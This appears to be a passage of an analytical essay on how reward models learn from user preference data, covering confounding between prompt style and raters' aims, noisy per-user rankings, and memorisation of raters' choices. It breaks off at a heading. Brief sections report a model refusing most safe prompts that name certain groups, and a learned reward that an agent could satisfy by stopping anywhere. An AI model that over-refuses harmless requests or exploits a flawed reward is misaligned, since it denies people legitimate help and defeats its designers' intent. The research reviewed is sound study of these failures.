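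The guesses improve with more text. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, obtained the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed messages in which users stated their age, gender or similar traits, then asked the model Llama 3.3 70B to infer those traits from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

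The model's gender predictions reflected both real signal and stereotypes. When it predicted that a user was a man, it was right 79% of the time, though men made up only 66% of the sample, so its predictions were informative. But it correctly identified 89% of the men and only 50% of the women, and its explanations often cited programming or finance as evidence that a user was male. Similarly, it treated technical skill and fluent English as signs that a user was American or British, which led it to misclassify about half of the Pakistanis. It also failed to identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over as belonging to that age group.

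A stereotype learned from the original training text, unlike an association learned from feedback, may never have been true of the chatbot's users, and changing the feedback data might not remove it.

### Do users disagree, or are their votes just noisy?

The second link requires different users to judge answers differently. Individual users in PRISM clearly do. For example, two participants asked which religion is best and received nearly identical refusals, but one scored the refusal 67 out of 100 and the other 90. Across 124 sets of near-identical prompts and answers, the gap between the highest and lowest score in each set averaged 36 points. Some of that gap arises because some people give higher scores in general. The sets are also not random samples, because participants chose their own questions.

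Choices between answers avoid the problem with the slider. In the US sample, even the most popular model would be the favourite only about 45% of the time when shown alongside three others picked at random. Groups also ranked the models differently. For example, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than overall, and PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans. But Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from samples of 100 people were very noisy, with only small differences between the top ten models, so a shift of a few places may not reflect a real difference in taste.

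Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) claim in *Personalized Benchmarking* that individual users' rankings of models diverge dramatically from the overall ranking. They used votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, compare two models' answers, and vote for one or declare a tie. The public dataset covers 20 models and 13,383 users, of whom 115 had voted at least 25 times. These 115 users wrote an average of 59 different prompts each.

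The researchers ranked the models separately for each user, by two methods. The first was Elo, a rating system from chess. Every model starts with the same rating, and after each vote the winner gains K(1 − E) points and the loser gives up the same number. K is 32 here, and E is the probability of that win according to the current ratings:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_loser − R_winner) / 400)).

The first vote between two models moves each rating by 16 points, and a win by the higher-rated model moves them less. The second method fitted the Bradley-Terry model to all of a user's votes at once.

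Gârbacea and colleagues then compared each user's ranking with the ranking from all users' votes, leaving out models the user had never judged. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With Elo, the average correlation was 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 0.48). With Bradley-Terry, it was 0.04 (−0.01 to 0.10), and 57% of users had correlations below 0.1. They conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most users and actively misleading for some.

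Noise could produce much of this result, so low correlations alone don't establish that users really disagree. Twenty-five votes involve 50 appearances by models, or 2.5 for each of 20 models. Suppose every user had the same tastes and the models' true win rates were evenly spread between 25% and 75%. A win rate estimated from 2.5 contests would have a typical error of about 30 percentage points, twice the standard deviation of the true rates. The ranking of a user with 25 votes would then have an expected correlation of about 0.45 with the true ranking, and 59 votes would raise it to about 0.6. The observed Elo average of 0.43 is not far below that. If the models differed more in quality, the expected correlations would be higher, which would leave more room for real disagreement.

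The gap between the two methods is another reason for doubt, because both used the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Elo smooths individual tastes towards the average while Bradley-Terry captures them better. But a user's Elo ratings depend only on that user's votes, and all models start equal, so nothing in the calculation pulls those ratings towards the overall ranking. If users shared no preferences, the Elo correlation should also have been close to zero. A more likely explanation is that the Bradley-Terry fit becomes unreliable with so few votes. Unless its scores are constrained, it gives a model that won its only contest an unlimited score and ranks it above a model that won nine out of ten.

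The confidence intervals don't resolve this, because they describe uncertainty about the average over users, which can be precise even if every user's ranking is noisy. A better test would be to split each user's votes randomly in half and check whether one half predicts the other better than other users' votes do. If it does, that would be evidence of personal preferences, but the cause might still be the topic. Someone who mostly asks for code will favour models that are good at code, without having unusual taste.

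### Does style add anything once the topic is known?

Gârbacea and colleagues also measured how each of the 115 users writes. They used LISA, a program that converts a text into 768 numbers, each standing for a describable feature such as omitted articles or a blunt tone. They averaged these numbers over each user's prompts to get a profile, then clustered the profiles into three groups. One group wrote formally, with correct capital letters and composed sentences, another wrote in informal fragments, and the third fell in between.

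This is decent evidence that people's typing habits differ in ways a program can detect. It is weaker evidence for distinct types of user, because the method would divide profiles into groups even if they ranged smoothly from formal to informal. The paper describes how users in each cluster write but doesn't report whether users in different clusters preferred different models, a comparison that would connect writing style to preferences.

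The researchers tried to predict each user's ratings of the 20 models from a profile combining 10 topic features and 768 style features. They trained neural networks on 97 users and tested them on the other 18. The baseline predicted each model's average rating for every user. Compared with this baseline, the networks reduced the average error from 0.688 to 0.450 standard deviations for Elo ratings and from 0.510 to 0.450 for Bradley-Terry ratings.

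With 778 features and 97 people, a network can find patterns that fit the training users by accident, so it needs to be tested on held-out users. The test here is weak because the 18 test users were not truly held out. The researchers tried many designs for each network and kept the one with the lowest error on those same users. With so few people, some designs will do well by luck. The baseline is also slightly too easy to beat, because the median gives a lower average absolute error than the mean when ratings are skewed.

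The results also don't show whether style contributed at all. Gârbacea and colleagues don't report a version with only topic features or only style features, so the whole improvement could come from topic. The style features also partly reflect topic. For example, one records whether a user avoids words about motion, which surely depends on whether the user is asking about football or tax.

Neplenbroek and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison, but they studied the advice models give, not the answers users prefer. They added a standard question, such as what salary to ask for, to the end of thousands of real conversations and tested which features predicted the model's reply, including the earlier conversation's topic, politeness, readability, sentence length and emotion, and the user's demographics. Topics were generally the strongest predictors. In one case, earlier talk of luxury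 travel raised the recommended salary, while talk of budgets or job hunting lowered it.

The model Gemma recommended salaries that differed by $1,494 on average between two users from the same demographic group who had discussed the same topic. The gap rose to $1,508 if the users came from different groups, and to $1,678 if they came from the same group but had discussed different topics. Adding topic to the regressions typically reduced the apparent influence of demographics by about 14%, so part of that apparent influence comes from the topics users discussed.

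PRISM and Chatbot Arena contain prompts about almost anything, so topic can explain many of the differences. But in a single-purpose product, such as a coding assistant, nearly all users ask about the same subject, and style may be the best available clue to who they are. None of these studies tested that case.

### From a group average to a single prompt

A group can differ clearly from others on average while its individual members remain hard to identify. In PRISM, about 20% of the prompts by non-binary participants concerned gender and LGBTQ+ issues, compared with 3.6% of prompts overall. But few participants were non-binary, and they wrote only 14 of the 286 prompts on the topic, while women wrote 168. Guessing that the author of such a prompt was non-binary would therefore be wrong about 95% of the time.

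Courtesy is an even weaker clue. If the survey's averages are accurate and a chatbot receives equally many prompts from lower-class and upper-class users, a prompt with a greeting, "please" or thanks would come from a lower-class user about 60% of the time. The roughly 95% of prompts without any of these would be split almost exactly evenly between the two groups. A long record of one person's prompts is much more revealing. Zaman and Garimella found that the first 5% of a history was usually enough for a stable guess at gender or country, but their participants had sent over a thousand messages each on average, so that share typically amounts to dozens of prompts.

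A reward model can learn the cue without identifying anyone, though, as long as people choose slightly differently after one kind of prompt than after another. Suppose, for illustration, that upper-class users prefer short answers 80% of the time and lower-class users 30% of the time, like the developers and newcomers in the coding example. Given the survey's rates of courtesy, users would pick the short answer 50% of the time after a courteous prompt and 55% of the time after any other. That five-point difference would begin to stand out from random error in a log of around 8,000 comparisons, and WildReward's training set was more than 20 times that size.

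The last stage of training would enlarge it. With β at 0.1, as before, the chatbot would give short answers to about 89% of the prompts without courtesy words but 52% of the courteous ones. So a cue that barely helps in guessing who wrote a prompt could still visibly change the answers. The calculation depends on a gap in preferences between these groups that nobody has measured, and on a difference in courtesy that may be due to chance.

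## Helpful and harmless prompts: an experiment on confounding

Studies of real users can't control how strongly users' writing is associated with their preferences, but an experiment can set the strength of that association and measure how it affects a reward model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did this with the HH-RLHF dataset. They used the theory of causal inference, which statisticians developed for questions such as whether a drug works, to explain why a reward model trained on users' own prompts can go wrong.

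### A prompt as a treatment

In a drug trial, each patient gets either the drug or a placebo, and the doctors see only the outcome of the treatment that patient got. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe preference data in the same way, with the prompt and its two answers as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome.

Let L(x; y₁, y₂) be the choice a particular person would make between answers y₁ and y₂ to prompt x, where 1 means the first answer and 0 the second. Each person has such a choice for every possible set of texts, but the data contain only the choice L they made for the texts they saw, X, Y₁ and Y₂. A company wants to know the average of L(x; y₁, y₂) over everyone who might use its chatbot, but it can average only the choices of people who happened to see x. The two averages are equal under three assumptions.

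1. Consistency: L = L(X; Y₁, Y₂). The recorded choice is the one the person would make about exactly those texts. This fails if, say, the company stores a full answer but the app displayed only the first half.
2. No unobserved confounding: L(x; y₁, y₂) ⊥ (X, Y₁, Y₂), where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". The texts a person sees carry no information about what that person would choose.
3. Positivity: 0 < P(X = x, Y₁ = y₁, Y₂ = y₂) < 1. Every combination of texts has some chance of appearing.

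Under these assumptions,

E[L(x; y₁, y₂)] = E[L | X = x, Y₁ = y₁, Y₂ = y₂],

where E stands for an average. The left side describes what would happen if everybody saw these texts, and the right side describes the people who did see them.

The second assumption fails in the example of the invented coding assistant. The right side is 75%, the share of people in the log who pick the short answer after terse prompts. The left side is 55%, the share of all users who would pick it if the company gave them the same terse prompts, with half of them developers and half newcomers. The difference of 20 percentage points is the confounding bias.

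In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of medical experts and lay users, experts ask most of the niche questions, so answers with jargon do well on those questions in the data. The data contain few reactions from people newly diagnosed with a rare disease, who might ask the same questions and find the answers unreadable.

The standard correction is to compare people only with others of their own type. If C is the user's type, the second assumption becomes L(x; y₁, y₂) ⊥ (X, Y₁, Y₂) | C, meaning that among people of the same type, preferences are independent of the texts they see. The third becomes the overlap condition, 0 < P(X = x, Y₁ = y₁, Y₂ = y₂ | C = c) < 1 for every type c. This correction requires the company to know C and lay users to ask niche questions at least occasionally.

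### When overlap is thin

Almost no prompt occurs twice, so the overlap condition cannot hold for exact texts. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead assume that a limited set of features, such as topic, length and accuracy, captures everything in the texts that affects the choice. Overlap then requires every combination of features to occur, which is still hard to achieve. For example, questions about work tend to get formal answers, and complete answers are seldom short. If two features always occur together, no amount of data can show which one raters like.

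The researchers measured the effect of near-misses with UltraFeedback, a public dataset of AI-scored answers. They invented a rater who values each answer at one quarter of its truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score. Each reward model was trained on 15,000 comparisons with this rater's choices, but not the scores. The researchers varied how strongly the two qualities were correlated in the training data, then tested the models on new comparisons of the same kind and on comparisons in which one answer was more truthful and the other followed the instructions better.

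| Correlation in training | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on similar comparisons | 69.3% | 68.3% | 67.8% | 67.6% |
| Accuracy when the qualities conflict | 64.5% | 62.0% | 59.7% | 57.8% |

Conflicts show how the rater weighs the two qualities. Suppose one answer is a point better at following instructions and two points worse on truthfulness. The invented rater picks it, since 0.75 − 0.50 is positive, but a reward model that weighted the qualities equally would pick the other. If the scores follow a normal distribution, conflicts make up half of all comparisons at a correlation of 0 but only 14% at 0.9, so the model has much less evidence about the weights at the higher correlation.

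Even a model trained on uncorrelated data judges conflicts less accurately than similar comparisons (64.5% against 69.3%), probably because the two qualities partly offset each other and leave the answers close in value. The effect of the correlation is therefore the fall from 64.5% to 57.8%, not the whole gap between the rows. Accuracy on similar comparisons hardly changes. The correlation doesn't need to be extreme to matter, and across UltraFeedback as a whole it is 0.63.

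More data would help here, because any correlation below 1 leaves some conflicting examples to learn from. It did not help the coding assistant, because its log did not record whether the user was a developer.

When the data barely separate two explanations, chance can decide which one a model learns. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) trained reward models for a simulated agent that has to carry a glass of water to a goal. The water settles when the agent stops, and an agent that goes straight to the goal stops there, so still water is a good sign of success. With the standard method, results varied widely across five random seeds, depending on whether the reward model had learned to reward reaching the goal or still water, which the agent could get by stopping anywhere.

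### Averaging over people who disagree

Assigning prompts at random removes the confounding, but people can still disagree about the responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the feedback but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is or which instructions the rater followed. Its example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on everyone's feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly benefits the majority but seriously harms the students who needed the money.

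Siththaranjan and colleagues prove what a Bradley-Terry reward model does with such data. It ranks answers by their Borda count, named after a voting rule in which candidates earn points for each rival they beat. For an answer a from a set A of possible answers,

BC(a) = (1 / |A|) · Σ_b P(a rater prefers a to b),

which is the average share of people who prefer a, taken over all the answers b it could face. (A contest with itself counts as one half.) The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

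The Borda count can favour an answer that is neither the most valuable nor the majority's choice. In a numerical example from their proofs, answer a is worth 10 to 60% of people and nothing to the rest. Answer b is worth 3 to 90% of people (including all of those who like a) and 1 to the rest, and answer c is worth 2 to everyone. On average a is worth 6, b 2.8 and c 2, and 60% of people prefer a to each of the others. But 90% prefer b to c. The Borda counts are:

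- a: (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.57
- b: (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.60
- c: (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.33

The reward model gives b the highest score because b beats c so reliably and comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer one answer to the other.

No method can always recover the strength of raters' preferences from comparisons alone. Suppose half the raters gain 3 from an answer and the other half lose 1, so its average value is 1. If the first half gained 1 and the second half lost 3, its average value would be −1. In both cases, 50% of raters prefer the answer to an alternative worth 0 to everyone, so the data are identical. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that voters can gain by misreporting their preferences under the Borda count, which gives raters a reason to do the same.

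These results concern a single population that judges the same answers. Confounding adds a further problem because the population changes with the prompt. With only two answers, as in the coding assistant, the Borda count is equivalent to a majority vote, and the prompt's style determines which group has the majority.

### The two halves of HH-RLHF

HH-RLHF has an unusually clear confounder, which is whether the rater's aim was helpfulness or harmlessness. The aim affected both the prompts raters wrote (ordinary requests or attempts to provoke bad behaviour) and the answers they chose. When the aim was harmlessness, they marked the more harmful answer, so the dataset treats the other one as preferred. The aim depended on the task rather than the person, since Anthropic frequently invited raters who were provoking the model to switch to the helpfulness task.

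The helpful and harmless prompts are easy to tell apart. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) audited the dataset and found that the helpful half dealt with subjects like cooking, history and holidays, while the harmless half dealt with digital piracy, alcohol and relationships, and contained many slurs and crime-related words. A program that sorts text by topic found only one topic in both halves, made up of generic words such as "human", "assistant" and "help".

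*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the paper that introduced the dataset, suggests that a reward model trained on both halves may exploit this difference by first classifying the data and then choosing a score accordingly. In its experiments, models trained on only one half did much worse than chance on the other, which shows how strongly the two aims conflict. Larger models handled the mixture better, perhaps because they could better separate reasonable requests from harmful ones.

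Siththaranjan and colleagues found the same behaviour when they tried to study a reward model that has no information about which aim a rater had. In the original data, the prompt often indicated the aim, so models trained on it scored answers to harmful prompts for harmlessness and answers to ordinary prompts for helpfulness. To break this link, the researchers randomly chose half of the comparisons and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, relabel them under the opposite aim. After this change, the standard reward model's scores were a compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving, it preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 52% for a model trained only on helpfulness and 4% for one trained only on harmlessness.

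Models are often right to use the prompt. A request for help with a burglary calls for a different answer from a request for a soup recipe, whoever is judging. But models trained on HH-RLHF also learn cruder associations. Chehbouni and colleagues found that words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in prompts from the harmless half, while "old" and "young" were more common in the helpful half. They trained three older language models on the dataset, then tested them on prompts that differed only in the group they named. One model, based on GPT-2, refused 92% of safe prompts containing "African American" and 20% of those containing "older".

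This is good evidence that a model learned a shortcut from the prompts in a real preference dataset. The test used matched prompts, and the same model trained only on the helpful half refused just 0.1% of safe prompts in a more general test. Removing every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms lowered refusals for almost all the groups but didn't eliminate them, so some of the effect must come from elsewhere, possibly the models' original training text.

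Some of these responses are only loosely refusals. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, only 12% of the preferred answers in the harmless half declined sensibly or explained the harm. Another 44% were failures, such as an answer that missed the question, and the remaining 44% were harmful but less so than the alternative. Chehbouni and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases like "I'm sorry", which also catches a model apologising for not understanding. The cue they studied also differs from a typing style because it is a word with a meaning.

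### Six training sets and three models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used the relabelled data to control how well a prompt predicts the rater's aim. A prompt's type is the half of HH-RLHF it came from, and ρ is the probability that this type matches the aim of the person judging the answers:

ρ = P(type(X) = C).

At ρ = 1, only people concerned with helpfulness judge the answers to ordinary prompts, and only people concerned with harmlessness judge the answers to provocative ones, as in the original dataset. At ρ = 0.5, the type of prompt does not predict the aim. The researchers built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons each, with ρ rising from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Each aim accounts for half of the comparisons in a set. At ρ = 0.9, 3,000 comparisons have a prompt type that does not match the aim.

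All the reward models received the aim as an input (c = 0 for helpfulness, c = 1 for harmlessness) but not the prompt's type. For all of them, the researchers used the language model Llama 3 8B to turn each prompt and answer into a list of numbers, and trained small networks on those numbers without changing Llama itself. The three designs differ in how they use the aim.

The base model adds c to the list of numbers and computes a score from everything together.

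The multihead model compresses the text into a representation, ẑ = g(x, y), without using the aim. Each aim, helpfulness or harmlessness, has its own network, called a head, that turns ẑ into a score. The idea is that a text has the same features whoever judges it, and only the value of those features differs.

The adversarial model adds a third network, the adversary, which tries to guess the aim from ẑ. Training pushes the rest of the model to predict the raters' choices and at the same time to make the adversary fail. The objective is

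min over g and the heads, max over the adversary: Loss_R − λ · Loss_adv.

Loss_R is the usual Bradley-Terry penalty. Loss_adv is the adversary's penalty for wrong guesses,

Loss_adv = −Σ [c · log q + (1 − c) · log(1 − q)],

where q is the adversary's estimate of the probability that the aim is harmlessness. A confident correct guess (q = 0.99 when c = 1) costs the adversary 0.01, and a guess of 50% costs it 0.69. The adversary learns to lower this penalty, while the shared representation changes so as to raise it. The number λ sets how much weight this contest gets, and the researchers used λ = 1.

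The experiment uses an adversary to remove the prompt's type from the representation, because the model could mistake the type for a cause of the rater's preferences. In practice nobody would have labelled the prompts by type, so the adversary guesses the aim, which nearly coincides with the type when ρ is high.

### What happened as the association weakened

The researchers tested every model on matched comparisons, where the prompt's type fits the aim, and on mismatched ones, such as choosing the more helpful of two answers to a provocative prompt.

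| ρ in training | Base, mismatched | Multihead, mismatched | Adversarial, mismatched | Base, matched | Multihead, matched | Adversarial, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.6 | 59.6% | 62.4% | 63.0% | 61.3% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
| 0.7 | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% | 62.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
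| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

At ρ = 1, all three models score below 55% on mismatched comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. The overlap condition fails completely at this value, since no training example shows how a person concerned with helpfulness judges answers to a provocative prompt. Accuracy on mismatched comparisons rises steadily as ρ falls. Accuracy on matched comparisons rises with ρ, because more of the training examples are matched. A developer who tested the reward model only on data like the training data would therefore see its accuracy rise as ρ increased.

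Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that the multihead design makes the model more robust to the correlation between prompts and aims, and that the adversary strengthens the effect. The table supports the second claim better than the first. With no correlation, the multihead model beats the base model by 2.9 points on mismatched comparisons, but this lead shrinks to 0.4 points at ρ = 0.9 and disappears at ρ = 1. From ρ = 0.5 to 0.9, the multihead model loses 6.6 points and the base model only 4.1. The multihead model therefore looks like a better reward model in general, but more sensitive to confounding. The base model may lose less because it makes little use of the aim, which is a small addition to the very long list of numbers it takes as input.

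The adversary helps where it should, putting the adversarial model ahead of the plain multihead model by 2.7 points at ρ = 0.8 and 2.6 at ρ = 0.9. But hiding the prompt's type doesn't account for all of this advantage. At ρ = 0.5 the text contains no information about the aim, so the adversary has nothing to detect, yet the adversarial model is still 0.8 points ahead. Perhaps the extra task makes a small network less prone to overfitting. Subtracting those 0.8 points leaves a modest gain of about 2 points from hiding the prompt's type.

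A small amount of overlap helps the adversarial model a lot. Replacing a tenth of the matched examples with mismatched ones, which lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9, raises its accuracy on mismatched comparisons by 5.4 points. This is more than half the improvement from removing the association entirely.

### How much of the drop is confounding

The source of the labels is a confounder in this experiment, because crowdworkers labelled the matched comparisons and GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched ones. At ρ = 1, a reward model therefore learns only from human labels but is tested against GPT-3.5's labels on mismatched prompts. As ρ falls, the training data contain more mismatched prompts and also more labels from GPT-3.5, the source of the mismatched test labels.

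The two judges often disagree. When Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 label comparisons under the original aim, it agreed with the crowdworkers 63% of the time. (Anthropic's own researchers also agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, so this doesn't make GPT-3.5 a bad judge.) Even without confounding, a reward model that reproduced the crowdworkers' choices perfectly would score only about 63% against GPT-3.5. The right baseline for the scores of around 54% at ρ = 1 is therefore in the low sixties, not 100%. Missing overlap probably explains much of the remaining gap, given how strongly the two aims conflict in the human labels, but the change of judge may explain some of it. Using GPT-3.5's labels for the matched comparisons too would have separated these two effects.

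The result's implications for real users also depend on the strength of the association. Each model loses less than one point on mismatched comparisons when ρ rises from 0.5 to 0.6. In the survey of British and American users, a courteous prompt was slightly more likely to come from a lower-class participant. Classifying courteous prompts as lower class and all others as upper class would be right about 51% of the time, which corresponds to a ρ of 0.51. A combination of many stylistic cues would predict class better than courtesy alone, and a chatbot trained on the scores could exaggerate a small error. But Kobalczyk and van der Schaar did not train a chatbot, and the large losses in their experiment occur at values of ρ that nobody has shown prompt style to reach.

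The experiment also does not isolate style. Ordinary and provocative prompts ask for different things, so they can't be paired as prompts that differ only in style. Capital letters are a weaker signal for a reward model than a request for stolen passwords, and the model might learn that signal more slowly or not at all.

The models also had access to each rater's aim, which a company training on its logs would lack. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge this and suggest asking users to explain their choices, or inferring their aims from demographics and past conversations. The closest evidence on what happens when the aim is missing comes from Siththaranjan and colleagues, who observed that reward models inferred it from the prompt. They report this in an appendix, without measurements, to explain why they changed the data.

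### What the adversary might remove

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar want the representation to discard the prompt's type and keep every feature that affects the reward. These goals conflict if the type itself affects the reward. Whether a response is harmless depends on whether the request is dangerous. Refusing is a good response to a request for a bomb recipe but a pointless one to a request for a soup recipe. Whether a request is dangerous is also the best indicator of which half of the dataset it came from. If the adversary succeeded completely, the harmlessness head could no longer distinguish the two refusals. The adversary would also push the model to discard some of the answer's content, because answers reveal the prompt's type too. For example, instructions for picking a lock imply a question about locks.

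The coding assistant does not have this problem. Developers prefer the short answer 80% of the time however they type, so once the company records who is a developer, a reward model can ignore style without losing anything. An adversary is safe when the cue has no effect on preferences within each user type, as is the case for terse typing in the invented data. In HH-RLHF, the danger of a request does affect those preferences.

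The published results are not enough to determine how much information about the prompt's type the adversary removed. On matched comparisons, the model can infer the type from the aim, so losing that information from ẑ need not lower accuracy. On mismatched comparisons at ρ = 1, the adversarial model does slightly worse than the other two, which would be consistent with such a loss, but it is only 0.3 points behind the multihead model. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar report accuracies for a single value of λ and no measure of how well the prompt's type could still be recovered from ẑ.

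In real prompts, the same words often carry information about both the writer and the answer needed. A question that gives a drug's generic name and a dose in milligrams per kilogram suggests that the writer is a clinician, but those details also determine what a correct answer must contain. Adversarial training to hide the writer's profession would push the reward model to ignore these details.

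## Reward models that memorise how raters were recruited

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose how strongly a prompt would predict the rater's aim. Verhoeven and colleagues instead looked in two unaltered public preference datasets for signs that reward models had learned facts about the raters. In Community Alignment, the strongest sign involved raters with little formal education, nearly all of whom were recruited in a second wave. The researchers conclude that reward models pick up this trait from what the raters write and choose. Their result is the closest evidence so far that prompts in real preference data reveal something about the rater, but it has simpler explanations.

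### What it means to memorise a choice

A reward model can predict a rater's choice because it has learned a general rule, or because it saw that very choice in training and remembers it. Counterfactual memorisation is a way to tell these apart. For each pair of answers, it compares reward models that had the pair in their training data with reward models that did not:

memorisation = (average probability of the rater's choice, pair seen) − (average probability of the rater's choice, pair not seen).

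Two comparisons from the invented coding assistant both follow terse prompts. A developer picks the short answer in one, and a newcomer picks the long answer in the other. Reward models that haven't been trained on these comparisons give the short answer a probability of 75% and the long answer 25%. Suppose that enough training on them raises the probability of each rater's choice to 95%.

| | Not seen | Seen | Memorisation |
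|---|---|---|---|
| Developer picks the short answer | 75% | 95% | 20 points |
| Newcomer picks the long answer | 25% | 95% | 70 points |

The shortcut of assuming that people who type tersely want short answers predicts the developer's choice fairly well, so the models need to memorise little about it. The same shortcut gives the wrong prediction for the newcomer, and the models can correct it only by memorising the newcomer's choice. Examples with high memorisation therefore tend to be exceptions to a shortcut.

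The difference is also the same for a pair that goes from 50% to 55% as for one that goes from 90% to 95%, so Verhoeven and colleagues analyse all three quantities.

### Twenty-five reward models for each dataset

PRISM and Community Alignment suit this question because the people who judged the answers also wrote most of the prompts, and both datasets record the raters' backgrounds. PRISM supplied about 57,900 pairs from 1,400 people. The researchers used a demographically balanced, English-only subset of Community Alignment, in which about 770 people in India and the United States made about 45,800 choices, each among four answers. Pairing the favourite with each of the other three answers gives about 137,000 pairs.

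For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta. Each rater's data went into 20 of the training sets and stayed out of the other 5. Leaving out all of a rater's data, rather than single pairs, prevents a model from learning that rater's tastes from their other choices.

To study memorisation, the researchers deliberately overtrained the reward models, making three passes through the training data although accuracy on held-out data was best after one. On Community Alignment, accuracy fell from 72% to 69%. A developer who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorisation. The researchers also repeated a smaller version of the experiment with a model three times the size and got very similar memorisation scores, but they compared only scores from PRISM, so this doesn't directly test the finding about recruitment.

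Next, they trained a small neural network to predict how much the reward models memorised each pair. Its inputs were the recorded facts about the rater and differences between the two answers, such as length, tone, flattery and willingness to comply. It explained 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment.

They used SHAP values to see which inputs mattered. For each prediction, these values divide up the difference from the average prediction, giving each input a share. An input that pushes predictions far up or down gets large values. The table gives the average size of these values for several groups of inputs, and only the relative sizes matter.

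| Importance for predicting memorisation | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which chatbot wrote each answer | 0.45 | (only one chatbot) |
| How strongly people preferred the chosen answer | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Emotional tone | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| The rater's traits | 0.06 | 0.19 |

In PRISM, the most important factor was which of 21 chatbots had written each answer. The reward models weren't given the chatbots' names, but they could detect their styles and scored some chatbots higher than others. When a rater rejected an answer from a high-scoring chatbot, reward models trained on that choice did somewhat worse than usual, and those not trained on it did much worse. This matches the newcomer's row in the example, where the shortcut fails and memorisation partly makes up for it.

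The shortcut has some basis, because the reward models ranked the chatbots much as the human raters did. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, was between 0.81 and 0.85. But the shortcut would mislead a developer who used the reward model on a new chatbot that wrote in a favoured style and gave worse answers. It also relies on a cue in the answer, not the prompt. The rater's traits, which a model could learn about only indirectly, mattered little in PRISM, even though PRISM records far more of them than Community Alignment does.

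### Raters from the second wave

In Community Alignment, a single Llama model wrote all the answers, so the reward models could not use the chatbot's identity. The rater's traits were the second most important group of inputs for predicting memorisation, after the strength of people's preferences, and the most important for predicting accuracy on raters the model had never seen. Community Alignment records only each person's favourite answer, so the researchers estimated preference strength from prompts that several people had judged.

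Most of this came from one trait, having at most a secondary education. About 14% of raters had this trait, and they supplied 22% of the pairs. In the analysis, the trait was associated with lower accuracy on pairs the models had trained on and a larger drop in accuracy on pairs they had not. Together, these produce high memorisation.

Verhoeven and colleagues looked for an explanation in the prompts, but found no difference in English proficiency or topics between raters with at most a secondary education and the others. The largest difference was in recruitment. Around nine in ten of these less educated raters came from a second wave, which was meant to bring in more people with less education and included no graduates. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorise this trait specifically. They argue that the models must infer it from the prompts and preferences, since they never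 receive it as an input.

If so, this would be an example of the third link in real data, because a trained model would be using the prompt as a clue to the type of person judging.

### Does the model need to recognise the group?

The way the researchers split the data makes that reading doubtful. The subset contains about 110 raters with at most a secondary education, and on average nearly 90 of them were in each training set. If the reward models had learned to recognise such people from their prompts and had learned what they tend to like, accuracy should also have risen on the 20 or so who were left out, just as the link between terse typing and short answers helps a model predict the preferences of a developer who wasn't in the training data. Instead, accuracy on the raters left out was unusually low.

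At least two other explanations fit the results without the models recognising the group. These raters may have chosen less consistently, perhaps because they were less practised or cared less about the differences between the answers. A model can fit arbitrary choices only by memorising them, so noisy choices produce high memorisation and low accuracy on unseen pairs. Alternatively, the group may have had distinct tastes that the models could not detect from the prompts. The models would then have applied the majority's tastes to everyone and memorised the exceptions. In that case, the second link would hold but the third would fail.

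None of this rules out a learned cue. A model could recognise the group and still predict its choices badly if those choices were noisy enough, but the memorisation scores can't show that this happened.

The scores also don't distinguish between memorising a single choice and learning the rater's habits. When a rater's data is in the training set, the model has seen both the pair in question and everything else that person wrote and chose. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that memorisation varies much more among one person's pairs than between people, which favours memorisation of single choices.

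If the models detect something about these raters, it may not be prompt style. The researchers compared proficiency and topics, but they don't report comparing prompt length, punctuation, politeness or capital letters. The reward model's input also includes earlier turns of the conversation. If those turns contain the answers a person previously chose, they reveal that person's preferences more directly than typing habits could.

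### Education or recruitment?

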